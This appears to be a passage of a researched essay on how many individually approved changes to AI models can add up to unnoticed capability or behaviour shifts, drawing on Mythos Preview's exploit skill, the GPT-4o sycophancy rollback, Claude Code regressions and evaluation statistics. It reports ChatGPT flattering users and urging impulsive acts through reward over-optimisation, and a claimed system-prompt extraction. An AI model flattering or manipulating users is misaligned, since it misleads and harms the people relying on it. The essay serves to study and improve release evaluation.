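Anthropic tried to separate hacking from general ability in Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon after Mythos Preview. ITPro reported that the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security capabilities during training. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the model as ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but similar on security. Because Anthropic was trying to hold these skills down, the result can't show how far they would have risen otherwise.

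### Many small changes or one large step?

Even if nobody trained Mythos Preview to hack, its hacking ability may not have come from small changes. "General improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" could mean hundreds of small adjustments or a few major advances. The public evidence fits a large step somewhat better. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap over its previous models in many areas, and it attributed the faster progress to specific research advances. If Millidge is right that the training run was much larger, that would also suggest a large step.

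The newer checkpoint that AISI tested is the best evidence that smaller changes contributed. AISI took it as a sign that later versions of the same model can differ meaningfully in ability. More training or different settings could have produced the improvement without a new pre-training run. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the changes were small, or whether some of them concerned security. The improvement on "The Last Ones", from three successes in ten to six, could also be partly luck, although the first successes on "Cooling Tower" make luck less likely to be the whole explanation.

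Outsiders can therefore establish that the model's exploit ability was real and that better tools did not account for most of it, but not what Anthropic's engineers were aiming at, because that depends on the training data, the tasks and the reasons for including them. From the public evidence, I think general improvement explains a good part of the ability, especially the finding of flaws, but the source of the exploit skill remains uncertain. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was plausibly unplanned, but it is a poor example of an ability that arose from small changes.

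An ablation could show whether the ability was a by-product. Anthropic would train a second version of Mythos Preview with the same size and amount of computation, but replace all security datasets and practice tasks, including defensive ones such as finding and patching flaws, with ordinary programming work. Testers would give both versions the same exploit tests, with the same harness and number of attempts. If the second version did about as well, Anthropic's claim would hold. If it fell back to the level of Opus 4.6, security training was necessary, though general skill may also have been.

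To find out whether small changes were responsible, Anthropic would need a further comparison, such as applying the new post-training to the old base model and the old post-training to the new one. If the new base model had the exploit ability with either post-training, and the old one had it with neither, the main cause would be in pre-training. If the new post-training produced the ability on both base models, engineers could remove the post-training changes in groups to see whether one change or many together were responsible.

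Repeating all of pre-training would be very expensive, but Anthropic could start by running the exploit tests on each of the snapshots it saves of its models during training. A jump in scores soon after Anthropic added a set of security tasks to the training would support Millidge's conjecture, while a steady rise through ordinary programming and reasoning tasks would support Carlini and colleagues. An outside auditor with access to the snapshots and the list of training tasks could make this check without publishing either.

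## What went wrong when separately approved changes were released together?

Only Anthropic has the training records that could show where Mythos Preview's exploit skill came from. Two incidents with released products are better documented because the companies explained which changes they had made and which checks those changes had passed. In April 2025, an OpenAI update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made it perform worse. Neither system gained a new ability, but both incidents show that reviewers can approve changes without noticing their effects.

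### ChatGPT's flattering update

The GPT-4o update combined candidate improvements, including changes to how the model used feedback from users, memory and fresher data. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

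Results on the company's fixed test sets generally looked good too. According to OpenAI, some staff who tested the model by talking to it felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the usual term for excessive flattery and agreement. Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remembered a clearer warning, and three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

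None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written specification of model behaviour discouraged it. Managers had to weigh the testers' impressions against good scores and a successful user trial, and chose to launch.

The trial was a poor check for flattery. One of the new reward signals came from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also judged the model partly by such ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes a model flattering, and the same kind of ratings then make that model look like an improvement.

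OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Engineers changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

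The rollback didn't get rid of the flattery. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company stayed with GG to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The version OpenAI treated as safe had therefore already become more flattering, so comparing HH only with GG would have underestimated how much ChatGPT had changed over several updates.

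### How three small rewards can outvote a large one

In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A user shows the model a weak business plan, and the model can answer frankly or with flattery. The main reward signal scores the frank answer 1.0 higher. Engineers then add three new signals, each for a good reason, and each happens to score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. With one new signal, the frank answer still leads by 0.6, and with two it leads by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

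How often the trained model flatters depends on how strongly training pushes it towards high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with a standard idealised formula for reinforcement learning:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π_base(y) is the probability of answer y before this training, r(y) is the answer's total reward, and β is how strongly the training favors answers with higher reward. The table also uses invented values for the original probabilities (one half for each answer) and for β (5).

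| New signals | Lead of the frank answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 27% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 73% |

Each of the three new signals raises the share of flattering answers by about four percentage points when engineers test it alone. A reviewer who added up the three results would expect about 13% of the combined model's answers to be flattering, but in the example 73% are.

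The rewards add together, so anyone who knew all four numbers could have predicted the reversal. A reviewer who only checked which answer was more common would have seen no change after the first or second signal. Measuring flattery directly would have shown it rising, if the test was large enough to detect small effects.

The formula also shows why this mechanism changes a tendency more easily than it creates an ability. As with GRPO, training has nothing to reinforce if the model never gives the answer. If the model originally flattered 1% of the time instead of 50%, the same three signals would raise that to less than 3%. The formula is idealised and leaves out much of real training, but ChatGPT could certainly write flattering answers before the update.

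### Was it really the combination?

The evidence that the changes had a combined effect is weaker than the incident's reputation suggests. OpenAI gave a tentative explanation and no figures for the separate changes. It said only that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, and that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Other accounts put more weight on user feedback. OpenAI wrote in its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH identified one cause, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Lambert reads the incident as partly a standard case of over-optimisation, in which training exploits whichever reward is easiest to raise. He also thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it improved its tests.

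The analysis by Shapira and colleagues shows how training harder on a single reward, without adding a new signal, could have been enough to make the model flatter users. Frank answers may earn more on average while a few flattering ones earn extremely high rewards. In that case, weak training makes the model franker, but strong training can make it more flattering because the rare high rewards come to dominate.

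The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the flattering version's prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". Lambert confirms that OpenAI had updated both the prompt and the model's weights.

These explanations can all be partly right. User feedback may have been the largest influence but still needed the other changes to reverse the model's behaviour. OpenAI could test this by adding only the feedback signal to the March version, then training further versions that each leave out one of the other changes. If the feedback signal made the model flatter just as much without the other changes, the combination would not matter. OpenAI does not report such a test in either of its two explanations.

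### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code's problems came from its harness, while the model's weights stayed the same. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force in 2026 | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A faster and cheaper restart | A bug kept clearing the reasoning for the rest of the session |
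| Word limits on the agent's text | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell |

In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, so the company knew it was giving up some quality for speed. It announced the new default inside the product, but it misjudged what users preferred. Most users kept the default even after the company made the setting easier to see.

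The second change contained an ordinary programming mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the agent's earlier reasoning so that the agent can see why it made each edit. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of its reasons. The code had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as tests of its parts and of the whole program, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

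Anthropic made the third change to prepare for Claude Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. The new instruction capped the text between tool calls, and it limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no drop in the scores Anthropic was checking. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

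The three changes were never all active at once, though most summaries imply more overlap. The first two overlapped for twelve days, and the third arrived six days after Anthropic had fixed the second. But they affected different groups of users at different times. In late March, one user might have had only the lower effort setting, while another had both that and the memory bug. A third might have had neither, because they had chosen high effort and never left a session idle. Anthropic therefore saw what looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which was hard to distinguish from the usual variation in complaints. Reversing one change would not have made the cause clear. If engineers had restored high effort in late March, many complaints would have continued because of the bug, and the effort setting might have looked harmless.

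Some users gathered better evidence than individual complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic did not verify all her claims in its account, but the symptoms she reported fit the causes it identified.

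### Where changes did interact

The first two Claude Code faults would each have done harm without the other. Anthropic reported an interaction only for the word limits, which it said hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The 3% figure doesn't measure that interaction, because removing one line only shows its effect when the rest of the prompt is present. Engineers would also have to test the line without the other prompt changes, and Anthropic published no such comparison.

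*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025), published about seven months earlier, described two clearer interactions. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a fault that sometimes made Claude skip the most probable next token. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed to be the underlying cause and removed the workaround. That was reasonable given what they knew, but it exposed a different fault that the workaround had been hiding, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results.

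The other case began on 5 August 2025, when an error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and in the worst hour on 31 August the error affected 16% of requests. The routine change caused this increase only because the earlier error had not been fixed. These two examples are stronger evidence than the ChatGPT incident that harmless-looking changes can combine badly, because Anthropic could trace the mechanism in each. Both were ordinary software failures that involved no training.

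### What the incidents can and can't show

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but testing the finished product is not enough if none of the tests measures what has changed. The review partly worked, because experienced testers noticed the problem, but managers overruled them.

Anthropic also had a much better chance of finding the cause than OpenAI did. It could delete a line from a prompt, rerun its evaluations and see the difference. OpenAI had mixed its changes into one set of weights, so separating them would have required new training runs. Going back to the previous version was much quicker but left the cause uncertain.

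Neither incident supports the claim that small changes can add up to a new ability. ChatGPT's flattery was a change in tendency, and Claude Code only got worse for a while at work it could already do. The word limits do show that one sentence in a harness can affect coding performance without the effect showing up in weeks of testing. A sentence that improved performance by 3% on something nobody was measuring could presumably go unnoticed too.

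An unplanned ability might stay hidden longer than these faults did. Users noticed the flattery within hours and complained about Claude Code for weeks, and their complaints led to both investigations. People rarely complain about an ability they have never tried to use. So the lack of similar incident reports about new abilities is weak evidence that none has appeared.

### Did the fixes work?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider an early trial with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

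OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed test where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they may overstate the improvement if the company judged the model with the same kind of score it had trained on.

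Outside researchers have also found progress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study from City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also cites Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Telecinco's *ChatGPT apaga, definitivamente, su modelo de lenguaje más polémico* (2026). It had withdrawn the model once before, but brought it back after users protested.

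Current models still give in to pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 390 situations designed to provoke sycophancy, with a simulated user and the model sending five messages each. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% of the situations, compared with 26.2% for the best model, Grok 4.6, and 64.4% for the worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nearly all the failures came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

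An instruction to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy to 3.1%. But the model's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in separate conversations that tested whether it responded properly to people's feelings. A company that measured only sycophancy would have approved the instruction as a clear improvement. Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. It reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder, though they had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules.

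All this evidence is about how the models behave, but OpenAI had also promised a better way of deciding what to release. A drop in flattery doesn't show that reviewers would now stop a popular update because a few testers found it strange. The commercial pressure had not gone away either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

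Anthropic responded to the Claude Code problems by promising more specific controls. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change and keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff would use exactly the version that customers get. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence would reach users gradually, after a waiting period. Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

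These controls would probably have caught the word limits, since the wider evaluations did find the drop. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published a check of whether they work in practice. InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, but this is weak evidence either way. Anthropic's earlier record is a reason for caution. In September 2025, it wrote that it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers used. Less than six months later, it shipped the first of the three Claude Code changes, and its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported.

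## Why can checking each change separately miss the total?

Suppose a team makes twenty changes to a model between two releases. It compares each new version with the previous one and accepts every change that passes its tests. Even if the team does this carefully, it can badly misjudge how much the model has changed in total.

### Small losses that everyone accepts

Few teams insist that a change do no harm at all. Hugging Face's playbook accepts some drawbacks in return for a benefit, and Anthropic knowingly gave up a little quality for speed when it lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort. Suppose the team tolerates a loss of up to 1% on some test, measured against the previous version. After twenty changes that each cost 1%, the model keeps

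$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

of its original score. The team has lost 18% without breaking its own rule.

Unwanted gains can build up in the same way. Suppose each of twenty changes makes a model 5% more likely to complete a certain kind of cyberattack, and reviewers investigate only changes that raise the likelihood by more than 10%. They would investigate none of the twenty, but together the changes would raise the success rate from, say, 10% to about 27%.

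### Effects too small to measure

A test score is only an estimate, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different result. If two versions have true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of questions that each version must answer before the team can reliably tell them apart is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons between equally good versions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The team needs about 39,000 questions per version to tell 50% from 51%. With 500 questions, it can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. A real gain of one point would be statistically significant about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when there is no gain.

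The formula assumes that each version answers different questions. Developers usually give both versions the same questions, which reduces the number needed because only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If these make up 10% of the test, detecting a one-point difference takes about 7,800 questions in total, still about sixteen times as many as in a 500-question test.

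The total effect is much easier to measure than the effect of each change. If each of the twenty changes adds one percentage point, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, which the team can detect with about 90 questions per version. So the team could miss the improvement in twenty separate tests and still detect the total in one small test that compares the final version with the original, provided it had kept the original.

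### More combinations than anyone can test

Two changes interact if their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) gives the example of two changes that each help customers find what they need but make this harder when combined. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions*, an article on the company's product tests, describes an advertisement with black text on a grey background. Red text might attract more customers, and so might a red background, but with both, nobody can read the advertisement.

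Twenty changes form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,576 possible combinations of any size. To measure the interaction in a single pair, the team needs four versions of the model: one with neither change, one with each change alone and one with both. If Y is the score of each version, the interaction is

$$I = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0.$$

All four scores are noisy, so detecting an interaction of one point takes about 78,000 questions per version, twice as many as for a single change. The team would need 211 versions to cover every pair. Even if no changes interacted, about nine or ten of the 190 pairs would seem to interact by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

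Interactions that are too small to detect can still be large in total. Suppose each of twenty changes adds one point by itself, and each pair of changes adds a further 0.2 points. The individual changes contribute 20 points, and the 190 pairs contribute 38. If some interactions were positive and others negative, they would mostly cancel. A team that can't measure individual interactions precisely will have trouble telling whether they add up or cancel out.

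Machine learning gives some reason to expect interactions between changes. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues summed up their experience at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". During training, a model learns how much to rely on each input given all the others. If engineers add an input or change the typical values of an existing one, the model may learn to use every other input differently. The principle also applies to learning settings, the choice of data and almost any other adjustment.

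Because of this, an improvement in one place can do damage elsewhere. Suppose one input to a model always reads too high, and the model has learned to compensate. If another team corrects the input without retraining the model, the model will keep compensating and its predictions will get worse. Something similar can happen when a system combines the predictions of several models, which often works well because the models make different mistakes. Improving one model can make the whole system less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

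Old code adds to the number of combinations. Engineers often try an idea by adding an optional branch to the main program. Sculley and colleagues warn that testing every possible interaction between these branches becomes difficult or impossible. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

The principle comes from experience with real systems. Sculley and colleagues did not measure how large such effects usually are. A change may affect the rest of a model too little to matter.

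### Why approved changes look better than they are

Engineers usually keep the changes that score best, and some of those changes score well partly by chance. Suppose they try 100 changes that each truly add 0.2 points. They test each version on 5,000 questions, which gives the measured difference a typical error of one point. They keep every change that appears to add more than one point. On average, about 21 changes pass, and these appear to add about 1.6 points each. Their measured gains sum to about 33 points, while their true gains sum to about 4.

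Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Spotify's *The winner's curse* explains that when a test is too small for the effects it is supposed to find, only unusually large estimates reach significance. Amazon's *Overcoming the winner's curse* notes that a company is more likely to launch a feature when a test has overestimated its effect. Running more experiments of the same size does not solve the problem, because the bias can persist even with infinitely many, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

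Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, proposed a correction for the total effect of launched features. Suppose a feature has a true effect a, the test has a typical error σ, and the company launches the feature if its measured effect exceeds c. The amount by which this feature will inflate the total, on average, is

$$\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-a}{\sigma}\right),$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This average counts a feature that the company doesn't launch as zero. In the example, each of the 100 candidates inflates the total by 0.29 points, which accounts for the 29-point gap between measured and true gains. The inflation is greatest for features whose true effect is close to the threshold, because luck matters most to whether they pass.

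Nobody knows the true effects, so Lee and Shen use the measured ones instead, add up the results over all the experiments and subtract the sum from the claimed total. The correction is imperfect because the measured effects are noisy. In the example, it would remove about 24 of the 29 excess points on average, leaving an estimate of 9 points when the true total is 4.

*Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, a post on a statistics blog, instead recommends a multilevel model, which uses all the tests to estimate how much the true effects vary, then pulls each measured effect towards the average. In the example, the measured effects vary no more than noise alone would make them, so the model would pull them almost all the way to 0.2 and get the total about right. The example suits this method unusually well because every change has the same true effect. The team would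 also need to keep records of the changes it rejected.

Selection can also make side effects look too small. Suppose each of the twenty changes really adds one point to an unwanted ability, and the team rejects a change if its test shows a rise of more than one point. With the same amount of noise, about ten changes pass, partly because the test happened to underestimate their side effects. They appear to add 0.2 points each on average, or 2 points altogether, but they really add 10.

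### Abilities that nobody thought to test

More questions and better statistics can't help with something the team never measures, such as flattery in the GPT-4o update. The problem is probably worse for new abilities, since a team has little reason to test for something every earlier version failed to do.

Even a team with the right test may get no warning. If a tester had given each version in the chain model twenty attempts at the 1,000-step task, nearly all the versions would probably have scored zero, even though every change improved the chance of success. Shorter forms of the task would have shown the improvement, but only if somebody had realised that the longer task was worth worrying about.

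A change can also have effects outside the part of the system that a team controls. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its developers knowing. The developers therefore can't test how a change to the model will affect those systems. Two systems can influence each other through their users. If one chooses the products on a web page and the other chooses the reviews, improving the first can change what people click on and therefore what the second learns.

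### Are interactions rare in practice?

Companies that run websites and apps provide the best evidence that interactions between changes may not matter much. In A/B tests, they show the old version of a product to some randomly chosen users and the new version to others. Users are often in several tests at once, so analysts can check whether the effect of one change depends on another.

Microsoft checked for interactions between tests in four major products, each of which runs hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. The company had not tried to keep these tests apart. For each product, it picked one day and examined every pair of tests on every metric. In three products, it found no interactions beyond what chance would produce. In the fourth, it found them in about one in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric. No change clearly helped with one version of another feature and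 clearly hurt with the other. According to Microsoft, researchers at Meta also found that interactions were not a serious problem in their tests.

Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley (2024), in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*, reached a very different result at a large e-commerce company. They studied 27 experiments over four months, covering nearly 1.8 billion visits. For each experiment, they looked at the 50 others that overlapped with it most, and on average 21.4% of these interacted significantly with it. When they corrected for the overlaps, the estimated effect changed significantly in 71% of the experiments. In 68%, the ordinary analysis showed a gain where the corrected one showed a loss or no clear effect.

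Part of the disagreement is statistical. Abbasi and colleagues counted an interaction if it passed the usual 5% threshold, so chance alone would flag about 5% of comparisons, while Microsoft used a much stricter standard because it ran hundreds of thousands of them. Abbasi and colleagues also looked at which other changes users encountered during a visit. A change that brings more people to the checkout also changes who sees the experiments there, which could look like an interaction. But the gap between one in 50,000 and one in five is so large that differences in products and testing methods may also contribute.

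Microsoft acknowledges that it could have missed small interactions, such as a change that improves a metric by 10% with one version of another feature and by 11% with the other. It argues that this rarely matters because it runs most tests only to decide whether to launch a feature. Abbasi and colleagues also accept that the bias may have little effect on companies' decisions. But small interactions do matter for the total, since the 190 pairs that each add 0.2 points add 38 points together.

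Hosseini (2026) points out in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, a paper from LinkedIn, that when tests overlap, the measured effect of one change may not apply to any version of the product that the company could launch. If half the shoppers in a test of a new search page also have a new checkout, the result averages the search page's effect with the old checkout and its effect with the new one. AI developers face a similar problem when they test each of twenty changes on a model that lacks the other nineteen, then release all twenty together.

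Microsoft's finding probably doesn't carry over well to changes in one model's training. Spotify's *metric interaction effects* also reports that detectable interactions are rare, but specifies that this applies to experiments on different parts of a product, such as different screens, algorithms or user flows. Changes to a model's training data and rewards, by contrast, all affect the same weights. Direct evidence from training also suggests that changes can interact strongly. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the separate gains of four components gave a far larger figure than the gain from using them together. But Karpathy's twenty changes reportedly had additive gains, so strong interactions are not inevitable.

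The finding may apply better to some parts of a harness than to others. A faster file viewer and a new payment page are mostly unrelated. But two instructions in the same system prompt reach the model together, so they are more like the red text and the red background.

### More changes than people can review

Besides running tests, engineers read each other's code before adding it to a product, and an experienced reader may notice a problem that no test covers. This kind of review is becoming harder because AI agents now write code so quickly.

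*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

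The company reached its target in the tenth month. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still got an approval without comment.

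Combined with the growth in volume, these percentages imply that the number of changes without any human review grew about ninefold. Each month, the company was adding roughly as many unreviewed changes as it had previously made in total. Reviewing possible interactions between changes would be harder still, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of changes. If a team goes from 20 changes to 62, the number of pairs rises from 190 to 1,891.

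He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, so reviewers weren't just approving them without scrutiny. But these measures are too coarse to rule out security flaws or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which captured the gain in output but not the shift away from human review.

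This was one company making ordinary software, with many new projects and no limits on AI spending. He and colleagues think its productivity gain is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, and companies that use AI less may have a smaller problem with review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests that the growing number of changes may push teams towards AI review. In its survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their own review, while between 13% and 23% let it write review comments autonomously.

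Evidence from AI projects is less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024, before AI agents were common. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted individual contributors more equally. The rate was below 30% for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", but it had been only about 50% for them in early 2024, so AI does not explain all of the difference. Public code may also not reflect what happens inside the largest AI companies.

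### Which remedies help, and what do they cost?

No single remedy deals with all of these problems.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the finished bundle | Interactions among the released changes | Doesn't identify the cause |
| Comparing with a fixed baseline | Accumulated losses and gains, small effects | Developers must keep an old version running |
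| Holding updates back from some users | Inflated totals, accumulated effects, interactions | Some users go without improvements |
| Leaving out one change at a time | Finding causes, removing useless changes | Misses changes that overlap |
| Fractional factorial design | Small effects, some interactions | Needs dozens or hundreds of versions |
| Open-ended search for abilities | Abilities that nobody thought to test | Takes skilled time, and may find nothing |

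**Testing the bundle** avoids having to test a million combinations, because only one will be released. The test should use questions that played no part in choosing the changes, or the winner's curse will inflate the result again. If the developer builds several bundles and picks the best, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, the chosen bundle also needs testing on new questions. One extra round of tests costs little compared with training, so developers rarely have a good reason to skip it.

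**A fixed baseline** shows how far the model has moved over many releases. Developers need to run the old and new versions on the same test, ideally with the same harness, since a better harness could look like a better model. A fixed baseline matters especially for systems that improve themselves. Pu and colleagues warn that if such a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the score measures. Once the new model gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer show further gains. Developers can then add harder questions, provided they test the old version on them too.

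**A holdback group** is a small share of users who don't receive any of the updates for some time. CRO Learning Hub's teaching guide, *Long-Run Effect Estimation*, gives an invented example in which a company launches 15 features after separate tests suggested that together they would raise engagement by 8%. A comparison with the 5% of users who never received them shows a rise of only 4%, or perhaps 2%. This comparison includes interactions between the features, and it isn't affected by the luck that helped each one pass its own test. But a small group gives a noisy estimate, and the developer has to pay to keep an old model available. Withholding an important safety fix from the group would also be irresponsible. A holdback group can also miss unplanned abilities, because it reveals only differences in what users happen to do with the system.

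**Leave-one-out ablations** help a team find the cause of a surprising total. The team compares the full bundle with versions that each leave out one change, so twenty changes require 21 versions. Sculley and colleagues recommend regular tests of this kind to find inputs that a model no longer needs. The same method helped Anthropic find the harmful word limits and helped Prime Intellect's agents drop components that had stopped being useful. It fails when either of two changes is enough to produce an ability, because removing one leaves the ability intact and the team may conclude that neither matters.

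**Fractional factorial designs** get more information from each version by changing several things at once in a planned pattern. A full test of three changes, A, B and C, takes eight versions. The team can instead train four: one with only A, one with only B, one with only C, and one with all three. To estimate the effect of A, it compares the average result of the two versions that include A with that of the two that don't. B and C each appear once on each side of the comparison, so their separate effects cancel out. Each estimate uses all four versions, which reduces noise.

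With fewer versions to compare, the team can't distinguish the effect of A from an interaction between B and C. For twenty changes, a design with 24 versions can estimate every separate effect if there are no interactions. Doubling it to 48 keeps interactions between pairs from distorting those estimates, but measuring every pair would still take 211. Hugging Face's work on SmolLM3 shows that running this many small experiments is realistic. Hundreds of full-sized training runs would be impractical, and interactions in a small model may differ from those in a large one. Changes to a harness take much less compute to test this way because they need no retraining.

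**An open-ended search** is the only way to find abilities missing from the list of tests. Testers try unfamiliar tasks, look for unexpected successes and compare the new version with the baseline. Other AI systems can suggest tasks and check some of the answers. Suppose a new ability shows up in only one of every 1,000 kinds of task. Testers who try 300 kinds at random have about a 26% chance of finding it, and they need to try about 3,000 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that a model with the ability always succeeds at the task. Real models sometimes fail at tasks they can do, so a real search would have to be longer. Experts can improve the odds by concentrating on dangerous abilities, but then they again depend on someone suspecting the right ability.

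For most teams, the best first step is to compare the finished bundle with a fixed baseline on fresh questions. This requires only two versions of the model and avoids most of the errors that come from adding up separate results. Teams can leave ablations and factorial designs until the comparison shows something unexpected. They need to do the open-ended search regardless of the result, because the comparison won't reveal an ability that nobody has tested.

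## Can a new ability be predicted before it appears?

Testers would have an easier search if they knew roughly what a model will be able to do. A forecaster can try to predict a model's overall score across many tests, or whether it will have an ability that somebody has already named, but neither forecast identifies an ability that nobody has thought of. Research on such forecasts grew out of a dispute about whether new abilities are unpredictable in principle.

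### Sudden abilities or sudden scores?

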